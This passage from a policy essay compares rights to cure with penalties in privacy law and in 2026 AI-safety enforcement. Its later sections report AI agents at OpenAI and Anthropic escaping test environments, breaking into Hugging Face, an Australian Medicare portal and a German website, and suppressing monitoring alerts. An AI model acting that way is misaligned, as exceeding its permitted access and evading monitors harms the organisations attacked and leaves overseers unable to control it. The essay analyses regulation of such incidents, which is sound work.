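Connecticut's findings suggest that other companies learned very little from private letters sent to a few dozen, much as the Norwegian importers ignored a warning about more frequent audits. The findings don't show that companies were waiting on purpose. A small retailer may not have known about the law, and a more severe penalty wouldn't have helped if it didn't know about that either. Some companies also continued to break the law after the right to cure had ended.

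One could test the effect on other companies by checking a random sample of websites every month before and after a right to cure ends. If many more companies began complying shortly before it ended, they had probably been relying on it. But other changes could confuse the result. In Connecticut, the duty to obey browser opt-out signals began on 1 January 2025, the day after the right to cure ended, so companies had a second reason to rewrite their privacy notices that month.

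The penalties imposed after the right to cure ended don't show whether companies became more careful, either. Jam City's $1.4 million penalty shows that California had become stricter, but measuring the effect on companies would require a count of violations among those that never received a notice.

### Missing links and data already sold

The successful cures in California and Connecticut mostly involved faults that a company could fix on its website. In one California example, the company behind a social media app had been slow to answer people who asked to see or delete their data. After the notice, it improved its system for handling new requests and answered the outstanding ones, so the cure also helped the people already affected, though late.

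The mobile game's cure did less for its existing players. Its advertising software had made the data of players as young as 13 available to advertisers without the permission the law required. Removing the software and adding age checks protected future players, but the published summary describes no attempt to recover or delete the data advertisers already had.

The attorney general warned when introducing the examples that a cure might require more than starting to comply. But *Worth the Wait*, by the law firm Wyrick Robbins, concluded from the examples that a repair affecting only future conduct could be enough, at least to close an investigation. One data broker, for instance, had sold personal information without offering an opt-out link, and cured the violation by adding one. If enforcers of AI safety laws used the same standard, a developer that had released a model without a promised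 test could cure the violation by promising to test the next model.

Connecticut's office was more cautious about violations that affected children. In the year after the state's new rules on minors' data took effect in October 2024, it sent only two violation notices under them. It relied more on demands for information, because many of the problems were complex, not visible on a website and not easily "fixed". This approach seems sensible, because a notice is quick when the fault is visible and the remedy is obvious, but officials need to investigate a harmful design before they can say what would count as a cure.

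Connecticut has used both warnings and payments for late data breach notices, which can't be cured. A separate law requires companies to tell residents and the attorney general about a breach within 60 days of discovering it, so that people can protect themselves from identity theft. The attorney general's office sent 63 warning letters about late notices in 2025 and sought payments for the worst delays. Omni Healthcare paid $105,000 after taking more than 14 months to report a ransomware attack that affected 330 residents. The office has also said that a company that reports late again after a warning letter may face a higher penalty for a wilful violation.

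Companies often say they were still investigating a breach. The Connecticut office starts the 60 days when a company becomes aware of suspicious activity, not when it has worked out whose data was affected. California's attorney general will similarly have to decide when a developer counts as having discovered an AI incident.

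## The first enforcement record for AI developers

By early December 2026 there was no public record of a penalty against an AI developer under SB 53, the Texas AI act or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission had asked questions, and American states had begun to sue, but under older consumer protection and public nuisance laws. This is too little evidence to show whether AI developers respond better to penalties or to a chance to correct. It does show how one very large developer, OpenAI, behaved after its systems attacked another company. OpenAI spent heavily on corrections before California opened an investigation, and California now accuses it of withholding the details from investigators.

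### Questions from Brussels

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, only three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) counts more than 30 recipients but dates the letters to 1 September. The office asked companies about their use of outside experts to test models and their monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the AI Act requires both, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

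Later requests concerned the summer's incidents, in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and entered other organisations' computers. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies, and Virkkunen said it sent them more specific questions on 6 November. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Sometimes the companies didn't know what their agents were doing.

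The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

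Virkkunen said that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations can follow, which is close to the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. It is less certain whether the Commission can escalate beyond requests. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people, little more than one for each company that received questions.

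Lawyers also dispute whether the act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The act exempts some research done before a model goes on the market, but it also requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development. Bloomberg's sources think the escapes could count as a failure to do so. OpenAI might also argue that its agents' best-known attack happened in July, before the Commission could fine anyone.

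### Lawsuits under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint's title cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Almost a year after SB 53 took effect, there is no public record of a lawsuit or a notice of violation under it.

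One likely reason is that SB 53 covers so little of what happened. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident mainly if it injures or kills someone, and nobody was hurt. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices in general, and it lets Bonta seek court orders as well as money. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he wants such orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

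The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalty would be $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If it instead counted one violation for each person who relied on a misleading safety claim, and a million people had done so, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The court orders may matter more than either figure because they would force OpenAI to monitor its models and test them securely, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) explains.

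Texas also bypassed its AI law, TRAIGA. Ken Paxton, the attorney general, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 October under the state's deceptive-practices act and a child-safety law. Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification* reports that Paxton wants $10,000 per violation and a ban on releasing new models to Texans without an independent evaluator's approval. There is no public record of a notice or lawsuit under TRAIGA. Mondaq's *Texas' AI Law Is Now In Effect* (2026) found that the complaint portal was still not live nearly five months after the law took effect.

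In an announcement printed in The Post Newspaper as *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), Paxton alleges that chatbots have encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. TRAIGA prohibits companies from building systems intended to do this, but Paxton would have had to prove intent and give OpenAI 60 days to cure the alleged violation. He avoided both requirements by suing under the deceptive-practices act. The right to cure may still have helped other companies. The attorney general doesn't have to publish notices, so a successful cure could leave no public record.

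Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop the company's work on frontier models unless outsiders oversee it (Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). At the federal level, a senior official confirmed on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Reuters' *California attorney general issues investigative subpoena to OpenAI* calls the investigation the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue agents, but no public charges have followed.

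In January, Bonta began investigating xAI after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of people without their consent, and xAI said it had blocked such requests. In an interview reported in Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, he said that stopping does not excuse what a company has already done, and that he wanted confirmation that the conduct had stopped. He seems to see correction as a minimum, after which he still considers a penalty.

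### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous promise

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, the watchdog that also made the September allegations about missing risk tiers, soon alleged that the release broke SB 53. It argued that OpenAI's safety framework promised extra safeguards at that level of risk, in case the model acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not think this one could do.

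No public penalty followed, nor any public statement from the attorney general about which reading was right.

OpenAI's answer may well be honest, since most technical policies contain a sentence that can be read in two ways. But OpenAI wrote this policy, and it chose the reading that let it release the model without the extra work. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A similar rule would make sense for safety frameworks, because otherwise a developer gains by making its promises vague. A company's interpretation is also better evidence of good faith if it was published before the release than if it first appeared after an accusation.

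Of the three cases here, a right to cure would have worked best in this one. The attorney general could have sent a notice explaining how the state read the sentence, and OpenAI would have had 60 days to add the safeguards. If the notice had been public, all other developers could have checked their own frameworks for the same problem.

A cure clause might have let OpenAI cure the violation by rewriting the sentence it broke. ARI objects that a company can discard a commitment under SB 53 by publishing an updated policy, and that the law would not stop it from promising to do essentially nothing about a risk. A cure clause for frontier developers would therefore have to require the company to keep the promise as it stood when it released the model. The clause would also have to work quickly. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 by July, so a notice sent in May could have produced safeguards for a model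 that many customers were about to leave.

Ten months after the release, developers had neither a cure notice nor a court ruling to learn from. In this case, the lack of any public correction or punishment by the state mattered more than the choice between them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a closed environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the California complaint, OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

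OpenAI then made many corrections. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and more resources for stopping misbehaving agents. OpenAI published its own technical report and independent ones. In August it said it had paused some training for two weeks, and it held back some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger controls. By the end of September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that the company was also searching about 50 petabytes of old training and test data for further incidents, which cost more than $500,000 a day.

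At that rate, OpenAI every two days spent as much as the maximum SB 53 penalty for one violation, so the penalty itself can hardly have been the reason. Many of the corrections also came before Bonta announced his investigation in September, which is evidence that a large developer will sometimes fix a serious problem without a court order.

The evidence against good faith concerns what OpenAI told the state. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accused the company of answering his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. No court has ruled on these allegations, and OpenAI says it has been transparent and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.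 In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson objects that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can publish long reports and still tell an investigator as little as its lawyers say it can, because whatever it hands over may become evidence against it. This is a drawback of punitive enforcement. A right to cure that required proof could give OpenAI a reason to open its records, if the attorney general could reject an incomplete account.

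The phrase "ignored or missed" also covers two failures. If managers saw the signs and carried on because they wanted results, a larger penalty might have changed their decision. If nobody looked at the right log, the company needed better monitoring, and fear of a fine would have helped only by leading it to pay for that monitoring earlier.

If SB 53 had covered the attack and contained the Texas cure clause, and the attorney general had sent a notice on the day of OpenAI's announcement, the 60th day would have been 19 September. By then OpenAI could have submitted a convincing statement about its new test environments, its monitoring and its pauses. OpenAI says that on 20 September another agent got past the company's controls during training, and that it paused training of its most capable models. An attorney general who had accepted the cure would have closed the case a day too early.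 The new incident would presumably have started another 60 days.

The August corrections may still have been sincere. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and in November that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press's account of the complaint. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to fix the fault completely. If so, the only full cure would be to stop the dangerous work until someone does, and a cure clause written for missing documents does not specify when a company may start again.

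OpenAI would also have failed the EPA's test for companies that report themselves, because the victim found the violation first. It might have passed for incidents it found in its own later review, but only if it had disclosed each one within 21 days.

### The Australian health portal

An OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of Australian government websites in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, including a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The public learned of it on 23 September, judging by press reports cited in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which several advocacy groups filed against five AI developers.

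At least 85 days therefore passed between the access and the news. OpenAI may not have known about the access for some of that time, since it found many incidents only when it reviewed old data. The delay that matters for judging good faith runs from the day it learned of the access to the day it told the Australian government. A few days would be easy to defend, because a company has to confirm the intrusion and find the right official to tell. A delay of weeks is harder to excuse when the system belongs to a health service, because only the company knows about the intrusion, and the government can't look for stolen data or warn patients until it is told.

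OpenAI was slow to disclose another incident. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German website in the spring and used it as a message board, and that company officials had known for weeks without saying so. This makes it less likely that the Australian delay was a single oversight. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. That is a better sign, although we can't tell from the company's own list whether it left any cases out.

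The California complaint mentions attacks on foreign government databases that hold health information, but there is no public record of a penalty for the delay. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to tell Australia anything, since it creates no duty to warn the organisation whose system an agent has entered.

If a law did create such a duty, a right to cure would make it almost unenforceable. The attorney general would probably learn of a late warning only after the company had given it, and the company could then submit that warning as proof of the cure. The law would need either an immediate penalty or a penalty discount that shrinks each day the company delays its warning.

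OpenAI has itself proposed a duty of this kind. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs says developers should have to give prompt written notice to organisations whose security their models get around. He published the statement on 9 September, two weeks before the Australian incident became public.

### What OpenAI and its critics want

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing and to secure them better. Darren Kimura, the head of a smaller AI company, thought the rules could protect OpenAI from newer rivals that can't afford to comply, but added that the rules might be necessary anyway (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His worry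 supports limiting heavy duties to the largest developers, as SB 53 mostly does.

The company is less specific about what should happen to a developer that breaks the rules. Its federal blueprint, published before the Hugging Face attack, calls for "meaningful accountability mechanisms". It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but not block a release. In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks. Lehane's September proposals go further and call for mandatory national rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. They don't specify whether a company should first have time to fix a violation, and they name no penalty, so a developer could support all of them and still oppose any fine large enough to affect it.

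Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, argues in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that million-dollar fines are far too small for companies of this size. He thinks even billion-dollar fines would probably not be enough by themselves, because the government has to be able to force compliance. He also worries that a federal government with sole control over enforcement might enforce the law selectively or not at all.

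The calculations for a developer with $70 billion in turnover support his first claim, at least if the company weighs only the fine. The American paper mills responded to small fines, which is some evidence against the claim, but nobody has yet tested whether the largest AI developers react the same way. His second claim matters more for irreversible harm. If a model is dangerous now, someone needs to stop its use, and a fine of any size comes later. The suits in California, Texas and Florida all ask for court orders, which suggests the attorneys general see the same gap.

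A bill from Senators Schatz and Warner would allow much higher penalties, up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A violation fined at that rate would pass California's maximum on the fifth day.

ARI puts more emphasis on detection. It predicts that, without outside checks, the state will enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. Even that looks optimistic so far, because Bonta used other laws for the most egregious case of the year. ARI also complains that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. A right to cure can't help there, because the company has no violation to cure. In September Governor Gavin Newsom partly answered ARI's criticism by signing two laws that set up a framework for independent evaluation and auditing of AI systems, but ARI wanted outside verification to be compulsory.

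The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues is more hopeful about SB 53. Its summary focuses on verification and on giving the government enough information about serious incidents, and it treats the evidence the law produces as a basis for stricter rules later. On this view, a company that hides an incident does more damage than one that reports a serious incident, because officials then write the next law without knowing what happened. This favours leniency for companies that report promptly and severity for those that conceal incidents. One author has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI, so the shortage of independent experts may be as much of a problem for enforcers as the shortage of penalties.

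AEI also defends laws that hold developers to their own safety commitments. But the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how much such laws depend on an enforcer willing to say what a commitment means.

### Reputation, customers and investors

Developers also have commercial reasons to behave well. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Reuters, and investors may pay less for those shares if they read about escaped agents. At a valuation of $1 trillion, a fall of 0.1% would cost shareholders as much as 1,000 maximum penalties under SB 53. Large customers can also leave if they doubt that the agents they let into their own systems will stay under control.

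These pressures probably explain much of what OpenAI did in August, but they also reward delay. A company about to sell shares has a reason to keep an incident quiet until after the sale. Investors want new models as well as safe ones, and OpenAI told California that its stronger safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A rival that skipped the safeguards could release its model sooner, and customers couldn't tell from the product that the company had left out a test.

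Reputation is a weak incentive when the public blames a whole industry. OpenAI responded to the California lawsuit by saying that every major lab has the same problem. If customers believe this, they have little reason to move to a competitor, and a developer that pays for better controls gets little credit for them.

California is under pressure too. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but an attorney general in that position has some reason to prefer a private correction to a public case. The European Commission has to weigh President Trump's accusation that it uses its technology laws against American companies.

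OpenAI's pauses and its expensive review don't show that penalties are unnecessary, partly because the company faced the threat of penalties throughout. SB 53 was in force, several states were already suing over ChatGPT, and Congress was considering new laws. OpenAI may have corrected its faults because it was worried about its models, because it expected lawsuits, or both, and outsiders can't easily tell which from its conduct.

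The corrections also followed an attack that Hugging Face had discovered and newspapers around the world had reported. This publicity put pressure on the company to act. That pressure is absent when nobody outside the company knows about a skipped assessment or a late warning, and the German website suggests that OpenAI was slower to speak when only it knew the facts. Penalties are most useful for these hidden violations, if the state can find them.

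The lawsuits don't show that punishment works either. No court has yet ordered OpenAI to pay or change anything over the summer's attacks, and its later incidents happened while California was investigating it. If other developers conclude that OpenAI's disclosures only helped the state sue it, they may disclose less. To separate these effects, researchers would need to know what developers did about incidents that no victim or journalist was likely to discover. California says OpenAI has refused to give the state details of all the incidents the company knows of.
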